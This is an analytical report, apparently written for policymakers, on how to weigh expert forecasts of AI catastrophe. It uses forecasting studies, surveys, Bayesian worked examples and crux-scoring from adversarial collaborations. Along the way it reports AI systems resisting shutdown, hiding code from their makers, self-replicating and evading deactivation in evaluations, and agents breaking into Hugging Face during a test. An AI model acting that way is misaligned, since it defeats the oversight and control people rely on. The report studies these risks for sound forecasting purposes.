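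Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, which nobody has achieved, and people could not try again after an existential failure. A system that can modify itself could also store parts of its code where its makers could not check them.

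This is a good argument against anyone who guarantees that superintelligence will be safe forever, but it is much weaker support for a 99% chance of human extinction. Most software has bugs that never kill anyone, and the argument doesn't explain how a bug in an AI system would lead to extinction. Reassuring experts also expect bugs, so finding more of them would not show who is right. Even a hundred safe years would not disprove the claim that nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

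LeCun's argument is somewhat more credible. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as spam filters do. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. If he is right, people with such assistants should be harder to deceive, and no developer should hold a large lead for years. But he also argues that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. In those past cases, society survived long enough to respond, so they offer little reassurance about an irreversible harm.

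The AI Futures Project's warning is easier to test than Yampolskiy's. The project predicts that AI will speed up research inside AI companies well before it transforms the rest of the economy. If nothing like this has happened by about 2035, the prediction of self-improvement will have failed. METR's findings support the early part of this account, but they do not show that self-improvement will continue until AI far exceeds human ability, or that people will then lose control of it.

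### Where the disagreement lies

Koçak and colleagues used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI from almost 500 episodes of the podcast. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to look for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
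|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about causal mechanisms and future outcomes, and much less than expected about present facts or values. One common optimistic argument was that AI will lack the drives evolution gave animals because people design it. A common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. Both arguments describe mechanisms, so research can in principle help settle the dispute.

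Speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, compared with a tenth of their factual ones. Causal premises are also the ones people disagree about most, so an official may have to ask for them. The study covers guests on a single podcast, and language models classified the disagreements. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but they did not test how accurate the classifications were.

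Some experts may not know the rival mechanism at all. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about 10% of those invited. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown, because a system that someone has switched off cannot achieve its goal. (The survey's abstract reports that only 21% had heard of the term, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

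A common reassurance is that "we can always just turn it off". Among respondents who knew little about scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 41% agreed with that statement, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject well or fairly well. An off switch is a clear way to block harm, but an expert who has never considered why a system might resist shutdown cannot have tested this mechanism against the main objection to it.

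Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. The data also fit the reverse explanation, that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name, since 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

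The survey included a small test of whether information changes minds. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology. Their views barely changed, and the passages had similar effects. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptical experts would change their minds if someone explained the danger to them.

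## Do reassuring experts change their estimates when evidence arrives?

The passages in Field's survey barely changed anyone's views, but a respondent who already knew the argument in a passage had no reason to change theirs. To judge whether an expert responds to evidence, a government needs to know how much the evidence should have changed the expert's estimate, and it cannot wait until 2100 to find out who was right. It can learn something sooner by giving the expert several cases and comparing the answers. It can also track the expert's estimate of one danger over time and compare each change with the change the expert's earlier statements imply.

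### Different answers to different cases

Nobody can score a magistrate's sentences or a critic's reviews for accuracy, because no agreed right answers exist. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau looked for a measure that would work without them. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), they argued that an expert must at least respond differently to cases that differ, and similarly when the same case comes up again. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index divides the first property by the lack of the second:

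CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

An assessor gives the expert several cases, each at least twice. In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) calculate discrimination from how much the expert's answers vary between cases, and inconsistency from how much they vary when a case is repeated.

Suppose a ministry writes three descriptions of an AI system, one with mild signs of danger, one with moderate signs and one with serious signs. It asks four experts to rate the risk in each from 0 to 100. Some weeks later it asks them to rate the same descriptions again, mixed in with others so that the experts do not recognise them.

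| Expert | Mild signs | Moderate signs | Serious signs | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 10, 20 | 40, 50 | 70, 80 | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |
| Erratic | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 10, 20 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Constant | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Reversed | 70, 80 | 40, 50 | 10, 20 | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |

The responsive expert's average answers for the three cases are 15, 45 and 75. Their squared distances from the overall average of 45 add up to 1,800. Multiplying by 2, the number of answers per case, and dividing by 2, one less than the number of cases, gives 1,800 again. Each of the six answers is 5 points from the average for its case, so these squared distances add up to 150, and dividing by the number of cases gives 50.

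The constant expert shows no discrimination, since they would have said 10 whatever the description contained. Their ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but the zero in the numerator is what matters to the ministry. The erratic expert is harder to spot without repeated cases, because someone who saw a 10 followed by a 20 might think the expert had noticed something.

The reversed expert rates the most dangerous system lowest, yet scores as well as the responsive one. Because an expert can be consistently wrong, Weiss and colleagues call a high score "necessary but not sufficient". An expert could also score highly by reacting to something irrelevant, such as the developer's name.

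Weiss and colleagues tested how well the index tracks accuracy on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted at targets. The correlation between people's rank on the index and their rank on accuracy was 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting. These correlations are moderate and the groups were small, so the index is better for identifying an expert who ignores the case than for choosing between two experts who consider it.

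Experience may not raise the score either. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. Scores were unrelated to flight experience and did not differ significantly between the three groups. Either the pilots' experience had not made their risk ratings more discerning, or the score did not capture what they had learned.

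### How accurate forecasters revise

In the tournament that produced the first superforecasters, participants could revise their forecasts until the question closed. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed how 515 participants revised their forecasts on 481 questions. The average participant made one forecast and one revision per question, and each revision moved the probability by about 20 percentage points.

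Forecasters who made small, frequent revisions scored about half a standard deviation better than average, and those who made large, infrequent ones scored about half a standard deviation worse. Once they had the title and worked in teams, superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points at a time. Participants who often re-entered their previous number were slightly less accurate.

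People who revised their forecasts in small steps and people who revised often were both more accurate, but for different reasons. Small revisions were mainly a sign of a good first forecast, which left less to correct. Frequent revisers started with forecasts no better than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were much better. The researchers had also given a random half of the participants an hour of training in topics like base rates and combining evidence. Scientific American reports that the trained group then revised in smaller, more frequent steps and forecast more accurately, so people can learn to revise this way.

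A good forecaster may still make a large revision when a result is surprising. In the study by Atanasov and colleagues, the typical question stayed open for 81 days, and most of the news in that time justified only a small revision. When the researchers recalculated the final forecasts as if every revision had been 20–30% larger, accuracy improved by 0.3%, so participants had, if anything, reacted slightly too little.

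An expert's scored record, if there is one, is a better guide than how they revise their estimates. Accuracy on one set of questions had a correlation of 0.75 with accuracy on another, compared with 0.45 for the size of revisions and 0.32 for their frequency. But experts on distant dangers have no such record, and Atanasov and colleagues suggest using revision patterns in that situation. Nobody knows whether a pattern found on three-month political questions holds for forecasts about 2100.

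### The update that consistency requires

Revision patterns show whether an expert moves. To judge whether a move was large enough, a listener can use the expert's own probabilities. Suppose that before 2025 an expert gave a 10% chance to rapid AI progress and a 90% chance to slow progress. The expert thought that AI had a 20% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 if progress was rapid, and a 1% chance if it was slow. The expert also put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. Before the result, the expert's overall risk estimate has to be:

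0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.8%

AI won the gold in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, the chance of rapid progress becomes:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.020 / 0.029 = 69%

The risk of catastrophe becomes:

0.69 × 10% + 0.31 × 2% = 7.5%

An expert who held all these views and still says 2.8% after the gold medal has not followed their own reasoning. The same expert should have lowered their estimate if there had been no gold medal, with the chance of rapid progress falling to 8.2% and the risk to about 2.7%. That drop is much smaller than the rise because the expert already thought failure was much more likely than success.

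Only the two risk estimates come from a survey. They are the median answers LEAP's experts gave in May and June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). As in the XPT, a catastrophe means that more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. In their written reasons, worried and unworried panellists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe occurred.

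The other three inputs, the 10% prior and the two probabilities of a gold medal, are illustrative, and no forecaster supplied them. They imply a 2.9% chance of the medal, which happens to be close to the 2.3% that superforecasters gave in the XPT. The example also leaves out LEAP's middle scenario, treats group medians as one person's beliefs, and assumes that the medal is evidence about the risk only because it is evidence about the speed of progress.

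The answer is most sensitive to how likely the medal would have been under slow progress.

| Chance of gold if progress is slow | Chance of rapid progress after the gold | Risk of catastrophe by 2100 after the gold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 31% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 18% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.8% |

In the last row, the medal has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the expert is right not to change their estimate. Two experts can therefore respond differently to the same medal without either being stubborn. But an expert can also choose the last row after seeing the result, to avoid updating. A listener can rule this out only if the expert stated the probability beforehand.

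### How LEAP's panel moved

LEAP has asked one long-range question twice, in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. Panellists estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 includes agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times.

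| Group | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their estimates about twice as much as the experts did, which more than halved the gap between the two groups. The superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than the experts had, so this change was in the right direction. Their most common answer also changed from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century.

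Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one. These last two groups moved in opposite directions after the same nine months of AI news, so most of the large moves cancelled out in the averages.

These changes cannot be compared with the rise from 2.8% to 7.5% in the worked example, because the question is about impact, and a technology that cured most diseases would score as high as one that caused a disaster. The first round also ran during the summer when AI won the Olympiad gold, so some panellists may already have known the result. The panellists had not said in advance what evidence would change their estimates, or by how much, so nobody can calculate whether a change of 0.20 was too small.

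### Forecasts of biological risk

Researchers can make that calculation possible by asking for conditional forecasts before the evidence arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a study that did so. Forty-six experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

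The experts' median estimate of the risk was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

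A consistent forecaster who gave both risk figures must also have put the chance of a model reaching this level by early 2026 at no more than 20%. The 1.5% was the risk if a model did reach it, and a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole 0.3%.

By the experts' own figures, the o3 result should have raised the risk fivefold. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey by the same institute that shows no such increase. When 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists were surveyed after the o3 result, their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different participants, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves. The second group may also have thought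 that a written test reveals little about what AI lets people do in a laboratory. But they expected AI to help a lot there, which makes the unchanged figure harder to explain.

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, some of which had their safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three main tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

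Here the evidence was reassuring, so a forecaster who responds to evidence should have lowered their estimate of the risk. Of the 65 people who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but participants had by then seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so the results may not be the only cause.

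Leaving the estimate unchanged was defensible. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly five people succeeded without AI and four with it, and a trial with so few successes could easily miss a modest benefit. The trial also tested novices using mid-2025 models, while the forecast covered anyone who might cause an outbreak in 2028. The forecasters have at least recorded in advance how they would respond to a different result. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%.

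In the earlier study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An expert whose low estimate depends on these safeguards should raise it if governments fail to require screening, even if AI itself has not changed.

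### When informed people move least

Some people barely change their estimates because they have already heard the evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared 89 people's answers before and after an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments and asked him questions.

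| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | No change | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The better informed most likely kept their estimates because they already knew the arguments, and people should not count an argument again once they have taken it into account. Starting near the top of the scale does not explain the difference, because the familiarity groups began with similar estimates. But the survey results would look the same if people who know a subject well become set in their views.

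It was also a weak experiment. It had no control group, and the 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two people. Soares and Kestin ran the survey on their own event. Respondents chose from ranges up to 20 points wide, which would have hidden many small revisions.

The largest change is not necessarily the best either. The newcomers had heard an hour of discussion built around one advocate's case, and their confidence rose more than anyone else's. If LeCun had given the talk, they might have moved as far in the other direction. An adviser who moves towards the latest speaker does respond to argument, but their advice to a government would change with each new speaker.

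### The least impressive feat

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Soares's co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes asking experts a question that tests whether a long-range reassurance implies any near-term predictions. Most of a panel of famous AI researchers at a conference had agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, Yudkowsky asked for the "least impressive accomplishment" they were very confident AI could not manage within two years.

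The panel fell silent, and eventually two members gave tentative answers. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named a high score on Winograd schemas, puzzles in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50–60%, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80–90% within two years.

Yudkowsky argues that anything AI cannot do within ten years it also cannot do within two. Someone who knows enough to rule out feats for a decade should therefore be able to name many that AI will not achieve in two years. He took the panel's silence as a sign that its confidence was not based on any model of progress.

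That goes a little too far. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the panellists may have been reluctant to name a target in front of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who might have set his researchers to work on it. An expert can also be sure that a large advance is decades away without knowing which smaller ones will come in the next two years. But that expert can still name a more impressive feat that they are sure won't happen in that time. The more impressive the feat has to be, the less their reassurance rules out.

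A good answer also provides evidence before the two years are up. Within months of the conference, researchers had raised the Winograd score to as much as 70%. The prediction had not failed, but the panellist had less reason to feel sure of it. If one person gives a feat a 5% chance, a rival gives it 50%, and researchers then achieve it, the result favours the rival's view by 10 to 1.

Policymakers can likewise ask a worried expert what AI will surely be able to do in two years. If AI still can't do it by then, that counts as evidence against rapid progress.

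### Changed estimates and moved goalposts

An expert who changes an estimate gives a new probability for the same question, while one who moves the goalposts replaces the question so that the old conclusion survives. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he restated that claim and wrote of the models and the humans, "I think they are close now." He gave his reasons for changing his view, including AI's solutions to open mathematical problems and its results in forecasting competitions. He would have been moving the goalposts if he had instead claimed that forecasting competitions had never measured real judgment. His new view does suit his interests better than his old one did, because he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

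Experts who seem to move the goalposts after an AI success have sometimes learned that the task required less than they thought. Some people once believed that a computer could become world chess champion only if researchers made progress towards general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were of little use for anything else. Yudkowsky, who is not an AI sceptic, concludes that people learned more about chess than about progress towards AGI. He expects such surprises because the first impressive feats will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go changed his mind more, since its methods seemed more general.

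In the worked example, an expert who says "the Olympiad turned out to be easier than we thought" is raising the chance of gold under slow progress from 1% to 20% after the event, which cancels the whole update. The claim may be true, but an expert who misjudged the difficulty of Olympiad problems has probably misjudged other tasks assessed by the same method, and should now expect AI to do some of those early too. If the expert revises the difficulty of each task only after AI has done it, and never changes the forecast for the next one, no achievement can count as evidence.

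The wording of a forecast can cause a similar problem. The median expert and the median superforecaster in LEAP each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models had already been released, so the question stayed open, and the Forecasting Research Institute was right not to loosen its rule. But panellists who had argued that governments would leave restraint to the companies now had good reason to raise their estimates, even though their forecasts had not yet been proved wrong.

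### Good reasons to stand still

Some experts should hardly react to a dramatic result, because they expected it. Someone who gave Olympiad gold a 90% chance learned little when it happened. Others may think the danger doesn't depend on how fast AI progresses. If an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% whether progress is rapid or slow, the medal shouldn't change that estimate. Such an expert disagrees with LEAP's median expert about what makes AI dangerous.

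Separate pieces of news can also offset each other. In 2025 an expert could have raised their estimate of what AI can do because of the Olympiad, and lowered their estimate of its practical usefulness because METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Their forecast of AI's effect on employment might then have stayed the same even though they had updated on both pieces of news.

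Finally, a forecast can rightly stay the same for years if the event depends on luck. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the 1 appears. If AGI needs one more breakthrough, and researchers have a 5% chance of finding it each year, an expert can correctly say "about twenty years" every year until it happens. If AGI needs two such breakthroughs, the estimate should start at forty years and fall to twenty when the first arrives.

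This defence of a constant forecast gives a government little reassurance. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, it has a 23% chance of arriving within five years and a 40% chance within ten. The die analogy therefore doesn't support an expert who tells ministers that they can ignore AGI for the next ten years because it is always about twenty years away.

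## What happened when sceptical and worried forecasters worked together?

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to choose, in advance, questions or tests that could settle their dispute. Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to the usual exchange of critical articles and replies. In 2001 he and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, who disagreed about a common error in judging probabilities, designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They accepted the results but still interpreted them differently.

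A later attempt went better. Kahneman had found in 2010 that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising once they earned about $75,000 a year, while Matthew Killingsworth had found in 2021 that it kept rising. Working with Mellers, they reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, a later paper by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes how language models suggested experiments and helped researchers organise a dispute about how people perceive faces in a crowd.

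Kahneman and Killingsworth could settle their dispute with data on income and happiness. Nobody has data on the year 2100, so people who disagree about AI catastrophe can at most agree on what they would conclude from events before then. FRI asked 22 people to try this in April and May 2023, after the two sides in the XPT had failed to converge. It published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

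### The 2023 project

Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. FRI began its search for this second group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project.

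The two groups argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

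| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even at the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the other group. The strict definition explains only part of the gap, because when FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the median was 1% among sceptics and 32% among the worried group.

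The sceptics' arguments also explain little of the fall from 25% to 20%. GPT-4 had come out just before the project started, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI. One participant went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason.

FRI considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might misunderstand each other's arguments, expect different things by 2030, expect different things in the long run, or disagree about how to reason about the future in general.

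### Did they misunderstand each other?

After the XPT, critics had suggested that superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for AI risk. This time the sceptics read about it at length and questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. In a final survey, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. For instance, the concerned participants knew the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and the sceptics knew the concerned group thought alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) was a hard technical problem.

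The sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments did not perfectly match the group's own. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the group's list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence that the disagreement isn't due to misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, since a person can repeat an argument without appreciating how strong it is. But the result rules out the simplest version of the complaint, that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the danger to them.

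### How to score a crux

The participants and FRI came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. FRI turned the best ideas into questions and scored them by how much the answers should change people's minds.

The score uses three probabilities from each person. P(U) is their probability of the ultimate question, here an AI catastrophe by 2100. P(C) is their probability that the crux event happens, and P(U|C) is their probability of catastrophe if it does. These three determine P(U|not C), their probability of catastrophe if the event does not happen, because P(U) is the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each case is.

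The data FRI published with its code, *adversarial-collab*, include an answer from a sceptic with the alias Eve, who gave a 3% chance of catastrophe. Eve also gave a 15% chance that, before 2030, AI would play a major part in the worst cyberattacks and a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people. If this happened, Eve's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would still be 3%, so it must also be 3% if it didn't. The answer to the question therefore wouldn't help Eve estimate that chance, however important cyberattacks are for other reasons.

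Suppose Eve had said 10% instead. For the average to stay at 3%, the estimate without such attacks would have to be 1.8%. FRI measures the size of each change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average improvement in a person's log score from switching to the new estimate if the new estimate is right:

KL(new, old) = new × log(new / old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) / (1 − old))

FRI's figures use base-10 logarithms. The value of information (VOI) is the average of the two changes, weighted by how likely each is:

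VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

The divergence is 0.0230 for a change from 3% to 10%, and 0.0013 for a change from 3% to 1.8%. The value of the question is 0.15 × 0.0230 + 0.85 × 0.0013, or 0.0046. That number is hard to interpret by itself, so FRI divides it by the maximum possible value, which is the value of learning whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who starts at 3%, the maximum is 0.0585.

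| Eve's estimate if the attacks happen | Estimate if they don't | Value of information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (the actual answer) | 3% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.0005 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.0046 | 7.8% |

By this standard, even good cruxes were weak. Each participant's own best question scored a median of 9.5% of the maximum among sceptics and 5.3% among the concerned group. Questions that suited a whole group scored lower. The best for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030 (1.15%). The best for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their own estimates (2.43%).

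The sceptical and worried forecasters were both most interested in whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that people they trusted would change their minds only in response to important new evidence, so this interest was mostly not blind loyalty. But the median sceptic would not have reacted at all if alignment researchers had changed their minds.

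Several popular topics had no informational value for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4% and whether the government would require tests before AI systems are deployed. The sceptics gave a 20% chance, and the concerned group 10%, that AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium problem, almost certainly meets that condition. In 2023, three years before the proof, the sceptics had said that such a result would leave their estimate of catastrophe at about 0.1%. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was slightly lower if AI solved one of the problems (20%) than if it did not (24%). A sceptic whose estimate has stayed the same since the proof is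 therefore acting as the group said it would.

### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

The value of information concerns one person. To find questions that would bring two people closer together, FRI used a second score, the value of discrimination (VOD). It first measures their disagreement by adding the divergence in both directions:

Disagreement = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

Here a and b are the two people's estimates of P(U). The value of discrimination is their disagreement now, minus the disagreement they should expect after the crux resolves:

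VOD = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement if C + P(not C) × disagreement if not C]

The two people usually have different values for P(C), so FRI combines the two values by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive score means they should expect to disagree less, and a negative score means they should expect to disagree more.

One of the best questions by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI illustrates it with Blake and Yael, the median pair for this question of the 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. Blake gave such a finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, for a combined figure of 22.2%.

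| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The expected disagreement afterwards is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is roughly 5% lower than now. (Rosenberg and colleagues convert this into a fall in the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48. Averaging the two gaps directly gives 21.7, so the expected fall is about one point either way.)

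A positive finding from evaluators would worry both Blake and Yael more, but Yael's estimate would rise much further, so the gap between them would widen. Their estimates would move closer only if evaluators found nothing, because Yael's would fall towards Blake's, which was already low.

People who give low estimates also have little reason to expect to raise them much. A person who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. And most of the events that matter to a forecast about 2100 may happen after 2030.

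But the main reason is that the two sides disagreed more about what the finding would mean than about whether it would happen. The median sceptic gave it a 1% chance, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 1% if it happened and 0.1% if it did not. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance. If the sceptic had accepted that 25% and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe would have been 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%, still far below the concerned group's 20%.

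For comparison, FRI describes an imaginary pair who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so learning the answer would remove 99% of their disagreement. FRI found no real question like this.

The collaboration found some questions that would drive people further apart. One was whether the alignment researchers named in the question would halve their estimates. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic at one in a billion, would not move either way. Both thought the researchers probably would not halve their estimates, so they should expect to disagree about 10% more once they know the answer.

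Better cruxes may exist. FRI searched for them a second time in *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and obtained another 75 questions.

### The METR question in late 2026

The METR question resolves as "yes" if METR (then called ARC Evals) or a project with similar aims concludes by 31 December 2030 that state-of-the-art AI models have three abilities. The models must be able to devise effective strategies for replicating themselves without human help, acquire the resources they need, and evade attempts to deactivate them outside a controlled environment. The evaluators have to show this in real conditions or close simulations, and they decide what counts as "effective". If several projects disagree, a panel works out what most of them believe.

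By late 2026 there was evidence for parts of this. Researchers at Fudan University in China reported in December 2024 that two openly available models had copied themselves, but this bears on only one of the three abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 study *RepliBench* found that leading models could do many of the component tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is relevant to acquiring resources, but it was an incident during the company's own test, not an evaluator's conclusion about all three abilities. METR's November reviews of Anthropic mainly concerned the pace of AI research.

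This evidence is not enough for a "yes", but it makes a "yes" more likely than it seemed in 2023, when the median sceptic put the chance at 1%. The deadline is still four years away, so it is too early to answer "no".

People could still disagree about what a clear "yes" meant. James, a sceptic, pointed out that models might have the three abilities "in a very weak" form, that the question didn't require them to harm anyone, and that a positive finding would probably prompt people to improve safeguards. Some concerned participants said they would be less worried after a positive finding, because it would show that evaluators could detect the danger in time. If METR announces such a result, a government shouldn't assume that everyone who was already worried will become more worried.

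### The next thousand years

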